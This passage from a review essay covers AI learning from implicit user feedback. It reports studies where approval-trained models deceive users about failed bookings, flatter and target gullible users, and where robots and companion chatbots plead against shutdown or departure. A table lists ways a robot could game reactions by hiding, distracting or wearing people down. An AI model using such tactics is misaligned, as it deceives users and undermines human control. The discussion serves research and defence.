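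*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies the feedback that people give in ordinary chats. The first four rows below are the categories of complaint it uses, which come from earlier work. The last two rows are weaker signs.

| What the person does | Example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | "Write to my landlord about the boiler, but firmly" | He has changed his mind |
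| Points out an error | "That's not right" | He dislikes a true answer |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "It broke in March, not May" | He has misremembered |
| Asks for something missing | "Which law is that?" | He is curious |
| Replies more briefly | "ok" | He is in a hurry |
| Leaves | No further message | He has what he came for |

Liu and colleagues call all of this feedback implicit because users don't press a rating button, although a rephrased request is also an instruction for the next draft.

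They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models, and others from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Two of the researchers both labelled about half of the conversations, and the paper measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

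Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on the exact category. Careful readers therefore mostly agree about which users are complaining. Nobody asked the users whether they agreed with these readings, so we don't know how well the labels match what the users felt.

More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them.

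The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label the same messages. Its precision was 61% and its hit rate 36%, so for every 100 messages with feedback it would find 36 and wrongly flag about 23 others. Together with the published accuracy of 42%, these figures imply that about two-thirds of the messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have had higher precision than the model. One of the figures may be wrong, though, because the paper reports a higher accuracy (55%) for the harder task of also telling praise from complaint.

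Newer models are more dependable when they flag something. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used a recent GPT-6 model to find messages in which people dispute what an assistant told them. Of the messages it flagged, 88% also had a human label of negative feedback. However, the model found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate set.

Even a perfect reader of users' messages would miss dissatisfied people who type nothing. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Much of that silence occurred because most of the conversations consisted of one request and one answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures came without an overt sign.

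Newer models failed on fewer than 10% of a sample of single requests, compared with about 42% for the original ChatGPT answers. Potts and Sudhof note that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the users never saw the new answers and so could not object to them.

### Tone, pauses and sighs

A voice assistant could also detect dissatisfaction from the way a person speaks. In *Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 49 people talked to three versions of a voice assistant. The best was warm and answered at once, while the worst was irritable, took nine seconds to answer and spoke in a broken, noisy voice. The researchers measured features of people's speech such as pitch, pauses and "um"s. Some features correlated with satisfaction, and a model trained on them could classify good, neutral and bad experiences better than chance. But the three versions differed so much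 that telling these experiences apart is easier than noticing that someone is slightly disappointed with a letter.

Recognising a particular sound is easier still. A medical speech model in *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) recognised sighs in 563 of 598 test cases. But detecting a sigh doesn't identify its cause. The man with the letter might sigh at the draft, at his landlord, or because it is midnight and he is tired.

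General voice models are much worse at recognising a mildly frustrated tone. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) used a speech synthesiser to record 353 requests in four ways, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They told eight models to ignore the content and label the voice neutral or frustrated. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated-sounding recordings as frustrated.

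The models could detect some emotion, since seven of them detected strong acted anger in 73–100% of clips. Ten human listeners could hear some of the frustration in 15-second excerpts. They judged 65.3% of the excerpts correctly, labelling 56% of the frustrated ones and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated.

In two models whose internal workings can be inspected, Luo and colleagues found that information about the speaker's frustration weakens before the model answers. A simple classifier using the models' early processing of the audio could tell the frustrated recording from the neutral one in 67% of pairs for one model and 69% for the other. By the time the model began its answer, accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Developers might therefore do better to attach a separate detector to the early stages than to ask the model how someone sounds.

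A detector with the human listeners' hit and false alarm rates would still be too unreliable to justify acting on a single remark. If 10% of a person's remarks were frustrated, only about 20% of its alarms would be correct. It would need to combine tone with words, or listen for longer. Real frustration may also sound different from a synthesiser's version, so the 3.1% shouldn't be taken as a general hit rate. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) supports the broader finding, though. Some of the voice systems it tested still relied mainly on the transcript, while others gained from the audio.

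### Training models on complaints

The simplest way to learn from chat logs is to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from this. They then tried using what the complaint was about. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that people had complained about, either from the original request alone or with the complaint in view, and the researchers trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewrites. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users:

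| Model and source of chats | Short questions, request only | Short questions, with complaint | Long questions, request only | Long questions, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints helped on short questions in three of four cases and hurt on long ones in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that people already say what they want in long requests. A model trained on answers that reflect a later complaint may learn to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions.

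Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had two models revise answers from real chats with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed it in 53% and 26%. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked an AI judge which revision was better. The judge chose the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

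The judge saw the original request but not the complaint, so it often could not know what the user had found lacking. That is a good reason to distrust benchmarks that score answers this way. However, another AI model decided which problems counted as fixed, and on real chats that model agreed only weakly with human annotators (κ = 0.24).

The two papers are compatible because a complaint can improve the answer one user gets without being a good guide to answering other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only 47.9% of complaints should apply to all users who ask the same thing. As an example of one that should not, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan.

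In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use complaints to train a model without trying to work out what a good answer would have been. Their data is 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 had labelled about 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. For each answer that dissatisfied a user, the model being trained writes a new one. Training makes the new answer more likely relative to the old one. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

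The researchers applied this to two versions of the open model Qwen2.5. On WildBench, the best scores rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 55.1 to 58.4 for the 14-billion-parameter version. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, they rose from 37.7% to 46.6% for the smaller version and from 36.7% to 48.8% for the larger one.

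Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from longer answers. Corrected for length, the scores rise only from 39.7% to 42.7% and from 43.6% to 47.5%. A preliminary round of training had already brought them to 42.1% and 45.8%. That round used just 491 conversations in which a user disliked an answer and then liked the revision, so such complete exchanges may be unusually valuable.

It is also unclear how much the users' displeasure contributed. Training with DRIFT on a different dataset, in which GPT-4 had rated the answers and no users were involved, improved WildBench scores by about as much. The method may work mainly because it contrasts a model's own fresh answers with weaker ones from elsewhere. Training against WildChat answers that nobody complained about would be a useful comparison.

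A newer method learns from whatever the user types next, without first labelling it as a complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and ask how likely each word of its earlier answer now seems:

A = log [P(word | request, next message) / P(word | request)].

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a whole sentence, and objects. If the objection cuts the probability of the first extra word from 60% to 15%, then A = log(0.15/0.60) = log 0.25, or about −1.4.

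After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on the length-corrected AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. With randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7 and 84.5, and did slightly worse on hard maths and coding problems. When the next message had nothing to do with the answer, A was close to zero, as it should be, but it was occasionally slightly positive, so this method too can treat a change of subject as mild approval.

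None of these methods checks whether the user was right. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, people praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused, and many in the LMSYS data were deliberately trying to break its safety rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell well-meant signals from adversarial ones. DRIFT learns from complaints instead of praise, and its researchers found no increase in toxic answers or in successful attempts to get round the safety rules.

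### Displeased by the truth, content with a falsehood

Suppose the man's boiler has been broken for weeks, and he asks the assistant whether he can stop paying rent until his landlord repairs it. The assistant correctly tells him that the law where he lives forbids this. He replies, "That's ridiculous, everyone does it."

He is plainly displeased, but the answer is true. The assistant should check it once more, since a complaint is some evidence of error. If the answer holds up, the assistant should stand by it, show him where he can verify it, and help him find a lawful way to get the boiler fixed, which is what he needs. His annoyance is a reason to be briefer or kinder but not to change the conclusion, though a new fact, such as a clause in his lease, would be a reason to change it.

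Judging by Huang's data, a user's objection should lower the assistant's confidence very little. Huang compared 855 WildChat replies in which the assistant challenged something the user had asserted with 922 in which it endorsed the user's view, counting only users who wrote back. People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Whether the assistant was right mattered less. After a challenge, people objected 19.3% of the time when an AI judge considered the assistant correct and 23.8% when it considered the assistant incorrect.

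If 20% of an assistant's challenges are mistaken, these rates imply that an objection raises the probability of a mistake only to about 24%, while the absence of an objection lowers it to 19%. Figures from a second AI judge, which assessed a smaller sample, would put the probability after an objection at about 33%. By either estimate, the assistant is still more likely to be right than wrong after an objection.

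Tests with simulated users can hide this problem. The main simulator in Huang's study, a GPT-6 model playing the user, objected to 21% of correct challenges and 49% of incorrect ones. It even disputed statements that agreed with the view it was supposed to hold. An assistant that learned from such users would overestimate how strongly a real person's displeasure indicates an error.

Now suppose the man asks which law requires his landlord to repair the boiler within 14 days. The assistant invents a law and a section number. The man doesn't notice, so he types "perfect, thanks" and posts the letter.

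Other people overlook an AI's mistakes too. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated the correctness of an AI system's comments on their work. The 27 students who received correct comments rated them 4.3 out of 5 on average, and the nine who received wrong comments rated them 4.0. With so few students, the study could have missed a real difference, but the wrong comments didn't cause much alarm.

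*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows that a model can get worse when it learns from people who can't tell that it has failed. Small language models worked as customer-service agents and were retrained every night on the conversations that seemed to have ended well. The customers, played by another AI model, could not see the company's database, so they often thanked an agent that had not done what they asked. A separate model detected their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of the two agents went from completing 23% of test tasks to completing 4%. Some of this decline had other causes, since agents trained only on real successes also got worse overall, though by less.

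However pleased the man seems, the assistant should look up the law before citing it in the letter, or say that it couldn't confirm that one exists. If it discovers the mistake later, it should say so in the first sentence of its reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models' answers to factual questions averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which corrected the user's false belief. Only an explicit refutation reliably changed the minds of English and German speakers. Chinese speakers responded to a reply that combined agreement with indirect disagreement, so the best wording may differ between languages.

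### Unease about where a conversation is going

People can be satisfied with every answer and still dislike where a conversation is heading. Suppose the assistant makes the man's letter a little firmer each time he asks, then suggests mentioning a lawyer, then offers to draft a complaint to the landlord's employer. Each draft does what it is meant to do, but his replies shrink to "hm" and "maybe" because he wanted a working boiler and the dispute seems to be escalating into a feud.

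Research on chat feedback is poorly suited to detecting this. Researchers usually link each reaction to the answer just before it, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people are sometimes reacting to an earlier one. In the notation of Metz and colleagues, the target T here is the whole sequence of drafts, so a system that considers only the latest draft will search it for a fault it doesn't have.

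The closest evidence comes from two of the categories that Potts and Sudhof use for failures without overt complaint, though neither measures how users felt. They think the first, "the drift", needs a mechanism to verify that the assistant and the user are still aligned. In the second, "the walkaway", the user abruptly leaves. This was the most common category, but someone who walks away may be uneasy, bored or interrupted.

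A useful study would ask people at intervals whether they were comfortable with the direction of a conversation, separately from whether the last answer was good. Until someone does that, an assistant can watch for the user's replies getting shorter as its own proposals get more drastic. It should then return to the user's original purpose, for example by saying, "You wanted the boiler fixed. Shall we keep this to the repair?" If the replies were short only because the user was tired, the question does little harm.

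### What to do with "ok, I guess"

Kongsilp's experiments include a phrase almost identical to the one the man typed, "I guess that'll do." The first of three models built to read users' reactions classified it as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. The second was more accurate on that phrase but misclassified polite people who gave up. In a simulated shop, three of five assistants that relied on this second model collapsed after their first night of training, because it had counted between one and three failures as successes when customers thanked the assistant for trying and left.

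The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict. If it isn't, the assistant learns nothing from it. On recorded reactions, this version classified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of the five assistants that used it did nearly as well for two weeks as assistants told the true outcome. They then declined for unclear reasons, although few of their lessons were wrong. Real users may be harder to read, because the users in these tests were simulated and the third version's instructions included an example very similar to the mistakes it was later tested on.

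By that standard, "ok, I guess" isn't a judgment of the draft, so the assistant shouldn't record the draft as a success. The man's rephrased request is better evidence that something was missing. If the new request makes clear what he wants, the assistant should just write the new draft.

If it doesn't, the assistant has to decide whether to ask. Suppose the first draft had one of three faults (too meek, too long or too vague), that reading each new draft takes him two minutes, and that a question takes one minute of his time and patience. If the assistant's best guess has a probability p of being right and the other two faults are equally likely, correcting one fault at a time takes an average of 5 − 3p minutes. Asking first takes three minutes, so the assistant should ask when p is below two-thirds. For a two-line text message, which takes seconds to read, it should try again without asking.

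There is little direct evidence on when such questions help in a chat. Ma and colleagues note that asking people about their experience can interrupt the interaction, and Liu and colleagues make a similar point about requests for feedback. The robot study by Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues suggests that people tolerate checks when a mistake would be serious but tire of them otherwise. If that carries over to chat, the man would accept a question about the date of an eviction hearing more readily than one about whether he prefers "Dear" or "Hello".

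The assistant can often avoid the choice by stating its guess along with the new draft: "I've made this firmer. If the problem was the length, I can cut it." The tenant can ignore the remark if the guess was right and correct the guess if it was wrong. The assistant should apply his reply to his own later letters before applying it to anyone else's, since another tenant may want to stay on good terms with the landlord.

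## Keeping the system from managing people's reactions instead of its own conduct

A kitchen robot that learns from people's flinches can reduce them by behaving better, and a chat assistant that learns from complaints can reduce those the same way. Either system can also reduce these reactions by influencing the people who react, which researchers call feedback gaming. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. If the robot tries different ways of carrying the pan, and training favours whichever the woman reacts to least, the robot will drift towards the easiest way of avoiding a reaction.

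### How to get fewer flinches

Suppose the robot earns a point for every trip on which its sensors record no discomfort. The chance that they do record some is roughly

P(recorded) = P(close pass) · P(she notices) · P(she shows unease) · P(sensors catch it).

If the four chances are 50%, 80%, 60% and 80%, the sensors record discomfort on about 19% of trips. Halving any one of them lowers this to about 10% and raises the robot's score by the same amount, but only halving the first makes the woman safer.

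| What the robot does | With the hot pan | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the problem | Goes round the far side of the table | Close passes |
| Hides it | Carries the pan behind her chair | Her chance of noticing |
| Distracts her | Asks about her day as the pan goes by | Her chance of noticing |
| Soothes her | Says "You're perfectly safe" in a warm voice | The unease she shows |
| Acts where nobody looks | Waits until her hand covers her face | The sensors' chance of catching it |
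| Wears her down | Answers each flinch with a string of questions until she stops reacting | The unease she shows |

The robot could also hide the problem by taking a misleading route that makes the pan seem to be heading elsewhere. Passing behind her chair is faster than going round the table, so a robot that also has to be quick will tend to pass behind her. That route is more dangerous than the original one, because she may stand up without knowing the pan is there.

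Soothing or distracting people isn't always wrong. A nurse may chat to a child during an injection, and telling someone "you're perfectly safe" is kind if it's true. A reasonable test is whether the person would still be content after seeing everything the machine did and why. The child's parents would probably approve of the nurse's chatting, but the woman would not be content if she saw the pan behind her head.

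### Training a model on simulated approval

The main experiment on feedback gaming, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

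The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Report success, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
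| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The booking setting most resembles the case of the pan behind the chair. The booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to disapprove if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In all four settings, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

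At first, the model could exploit the approval of every simulated user. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of exploitable users in the therapy-style chats to as little as 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving the others sensible advice. The exploitable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

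The other 98% of users offered so little protection because the model could tell them apart from the exploitable 2%. Suppose a harmful reply gains g points with an exploitable user and loses l points with anyone else. If a model treats everyone alike, harmful replies raise its average score only when 0.02g > 0.98l, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give harmful replies only to exploitable users, which raises its score whenever g is above zero. A household robot can easily tell people apart, so it could learn to take the pan past whichever family member complains least.

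To reduce the harm, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, in some runs as 75% of it. This did little in therapy-style chats, but it improved the model's scores on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), which could give developers false confidence. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely reporting success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

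The sycophancy and toxicity tests were poor at finding the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either, because the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in real products. No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call the risky-choice setting unrealistic. The model was small, although they found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training for approval led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

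Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also deliberate feedback, unlike a flinch. Flinches may be harder to manipulate because people control them less, or easier because a robot can observe many more of them. In later work by Kongsilp, customer-service agents got worse by learning from customers' thanks, which is evidence that the problem extends beyond ratings, though those customers were simulated too.

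### A ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It started to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update included several changes, among them an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

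OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. It changed several things at once and called this an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings mattered. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI more generally blamed paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

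The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour, but none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was a poor check on whether the training had gone too far. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Their unease was vague, but it was more independent of the training than the ratings were. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

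### Discouraging people from stopping the machine

A machine can also put pressure on the person who tries to stop it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, mostly students, spend about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

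Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they had a choice, or were curious about what it would do next. Those who did switch it off took an average of 10.0 seconds to try to do so if it had objected, and 4.7 seconds if it had not. In the extra time, a robot carrying a hot pan at half a metre per second would move it about 2.7 metres.

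Nobody had told participants in the earlier study that they had to switch the robot off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) clearly told people beforehand to do so at the end of the task. When the robot pleaded, 35 of 106 people did not comply. This isn't an exact replication, because every robot pleaded, so there was no silent one for comparison. The 35 also seem to include people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. Even so, an instruction from a person did not stop the plea from having an effect.

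Őrsi and colleagues also report that people who felt more tension were more likely to leave the robot on. If the tension caused this, a robot could protect itself by making people uncomfortable. However, the researchers measured tension afterwards, partly by asking people how unsure they had been about switching the robot off, and someone who had just left it on would naturally score highly.

A robot can make switching it off unpleasant without speaking. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students switch off an industrial arm that had followed their movements as they sorted screws. Most people described the arm as having died when all its motors cut out at once, as is normal, but as having gone to sleep when it slowly folded up first. The gentler shutdown may make people less reluctant to use the switch next time, but it also made the arm seem more likeable and intelligent.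 Horstmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people hesitated three times as long to switch off a robot that had been agreeable or intelligent, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

Some chatbots make a similar plea when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. A language model posing as a user chatted briefly, said goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies were worded to make the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced no manipulative replies.

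The audit can't show why the apps did this. Most of them earn more when people stay longer, but several also let users chat with fictional characters, some of which may be designed to be clingy or domineering.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 people who had just finished a 15-minute chat. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds if the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and 63 seconds if it pretended to grab their arm. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra activity, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" A system that counted messages as a sign of interest would have scored all of these replies as successes.

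A machine can still have a good reason not to stop instantly. If the woman tells the robot to stop, it is useful for the robot to warn her, "I'll put the hot pan down first," as long as it then does so and stops. When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, the chatbot only needs to say goodbye back.

### People who manipulate the machine

People can also exploit a system's sensitivity. Williams and colleagues mention users who might deliberately reward harmful replies to spread them. Someone could also pretend to be frightened of a robot: a teenager might gasp whenever the kitchen robot came near, or a thief might cower in front of a delivery robot to keep it still while a friend forced the lid open.

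People who occasionally pretend to be scared would add few interruptions to those an ordinary detector already causes. If a street robot passes 1,000 people and its detector has a 10% false alarm rate, it pauses unnecessarily about 100 times. If 1% of people pretend to be scared, that adds about ten pauses. Someone who pretends repeatedly, or who can gain something valuable by pretending, is a bigger problem.

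The robot shouldn't try to judge whether fear is sincere. Detectors already struggle to recognise discomfort, and a robot that mistook real fear for pretence would keep approaching a frightened person. It is safer to limit what a frightened look can make the robot do. The look could make it pause and keep its distance, but not open its lid or cancel a delivery. If the same person stopped it repeatedly, the robot could back away and alert its operator. Designers should also limit how much one person's reactions can change the robot's behaviour towards everyone else.

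Sometimes two people sincerely want different things. Suppose the woman's father is waiting for his dinner at the far end of the table. She dislikes the pan going past her, and he dislikes waiting. He has Parkinson's disease, so his face shows little. If the robot detects 60% of her discomfort and 20% of his, and tries to minimise the total it detects, it will give hers three times the weight of his. She may also learn that she can change the robot's behaviour by grimacing.

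The robot should stop when she flinches because she might be in danger, but it shouldn't use the flinch to decide who gets what they want. Once the pan is safe, the robot can take another route or ask both of them. In a care home, where such conflicts would arise daily, staff should set the priorities in advance so that the most expressive residents don't set them by default.

### Defences

A simple defence is to let a flinch stop the robot without using it as a reward signal. The robot then gains nothing directly by preventing flinches, but it may still gain indirectly. Suppose training rewards fast delivery, each pause takes five seconds, and the sensors trigger a pause on 19% of trips. Pauses then add about one second per trip on average, so the robot would get more reward by passing behind the woman's chair to avoid them, even if that route were slightly longer.

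Designers can remove much of this incentive by leaving paused time out of the robot's score. But they should not give it extra credit for pausing, or it could gain by startling her. The agent in the model by Soares and colleagues has a similar incentive to cause its own shutdown when the payoff for shutting down is too high.

A total ban on learning from reactions would also prevent the robot from finding out what she likes. A compromise is to treat her reaction as evidence about what she wants instead of as the thing to maximise. Suppose 30% of people dislike close passes, so the robot starts with a 30% estimate that she does. If she can see the pan and doesn't react, the robot should lower that estimate. If the pan passes behind her unseen, she would have stayed still either way, so the estimate should remain at 30%. The robot learns nothing from hiding the pan, so it has no reason to prefer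 that route. This works only if the robot correctly judges what she could see, and designers shouldn't let training adjust that judgment to produce a better score.

Developers should also keep the detector separate from whatever they are training. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by making the detector less sensitive. The bench robot lowers its sensitivity when someone says all is well, but that rule would be risky here because a learning robot could benefit from asking questions that invite that answer. Separation doesn't stop a robot from learning where the detector is weak. In the booking experiment, GPT-4o-mini was separate from the model being trained, but the model still learned a form of manipulation that GPT-4o-mini let through. Changing the detector occasionally, or adding a camera that plays no part in training, would make its weaknesses harder to exploit.

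Another check is to ask people later. Someone other than the robot could show the woman clips of randomly chosen trips on which the sensors recorded no discomfort, and ask whether she would have objected. This should reveal whether the robot hid something or distracted her, because she can now see what happened. It is less likely to reveal that the robot has worn her down, since a person who has given up may say that everything is fine. In the companion-app research, manipulative goodbyes made people send more messages, but later reports showed that they also made people more inclined to quit the app.

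Auditors can look for cases where people's reactions improved but outcomes did not. If recorded flinches fall from 19 to 5 per 100 trips while the pan still passes half a metre from the woman, the robot has probably not fixed the problem. She may have got used to the pan, or the robot may now be passing behind her, which a record of its routes would show. For the booking assistant, auditors could compare customers' thanks with the airline's records. Auditors have to measure outcomes by something other than people's approval, or the audit will have the same weakness as OpenAI's user trial.

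Averages can hide harm to a few people. If a chatbot manipulates only 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Auditors should therefore take separate, larger samples of people who depend heavily on the system or rarely complain. This takes more effort than checking an overall satisfaction score, but a system can exploit these people with the least risk of a bad rating.

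### What EU law allows

A system that detects discomfort may count as an emotion recognition system under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines this as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of their faces. A robot that classifies a face as uneasy probably meets this definition, but one that stops whenever anything comes within half a metre probably doesn't. It is less clear whether the definition covers a robot that only detects a person stepping back.

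Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Marassi (2025) notes in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, detecting pain or fatigue, or tracking the emotions of a call centre's customers. The chat assistant may therefore interpret "ok, I guess" without breaching the ban.

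A robot in a care home is a harder case because residents live there and carers work there. An operator could reasonably rely on the safety exception to have the robot pause when a carer recoils from a hot pan, but not to use the same camera to track which carers look unhappy.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has also required organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the notice must be clear and accessible and come no later than the first exposure. It can be a sign, an icon or a spoken message. The duty to inform people includes children and also applies when software analyses recordings afterwards. Some police uses are exempt.

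The care home would have to inform residents and visitors, but a family using a robot privately at home would not have to inform its guests. Article 50(3) doesn't require the notice to explain why the system reads emotions, although data protection law may. Giving notice also doesn't make an unlawful use lawful. A notice may also lead people to fake their reactions, since they learn from it that the robot responds to how they look.

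The Commission's guidelines classify all emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban as high-risk, which brings further obligations. The EU postponed these obligations in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

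## Judging whether implicit signals make a system correctable

A corrigible system has to let people stop it even when it calculates that they are mistaken. A kitchen robot could read discomfort accurately, and never try to influence it, without meeting that requirement. It might detect the woman in the chair leaning back, calculate that she is mistaken, and continue anyway, so leaning back may not do the job of a stop button.

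### An argument that reactions are enough

The case for relying on reactions alone has five premises:

1. People show discomfort at whatever they would want the system to stop doing.
2. The system detects the discomfort.
3. It attributes the discomfort to its own conduct.
4. It then stops, even if it is confident that it is doing the right thing.
5. It does nothing to shape what people show.

If all five were true almost all the time, people could stop the system just by reacting to it. But if each were true in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the system would stop in only 59% of the cases where people wanted it to.

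The premise about showing discomfort is the weakest, because people can't react to harm they don't see. Suppose the robot leaves cooked chicken on the counter overnight and serves it the next day. The woman enjoys her lunch, and a perfect detector records that she is content. The man who posts a letter citing an invented law is content too. Deception is the extreme case, since people who believe a lie don't react to being deceived. Better sensors can't solve this problem, because the person feels no discomfort for them to detect.

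A system could reduce the problem by telling people what it is doing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a requirement from Carey and Everitt that a system keep people informed enough to request shutdown when that would help. If the robot told the woman that the chicken had been out for nine hours, she would probably grimace, but she could also tell it to throw the chicken away, which would be a much clearer signal.

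People can also want to stop a machine without feeling discomfort. An owner who learns that the manufacturer has recalled the robot may switch it off calmly. Conversely, a patient may wince throughout a physiotherapy session that he wants to finish. Even visible reactions to a mistake can be misleading. When participants taught a robot to dance, Hayes and colleagues saw some incongruent behaviour that made positive and negative feedback harder to tell apart.

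The premises about detection and attribution are also doubtful at present. Detectors usually do only a little better than chance with new people, and robots have only crude ways to tell whether someone is frowning at them or at a phone. Engineers may improve both, and they have partial defences against systems that shape people's reactions. But however good the detector is, whether a confident system stops depends on how it weighs what it detects against everything else it has learned.

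### The off-switch game

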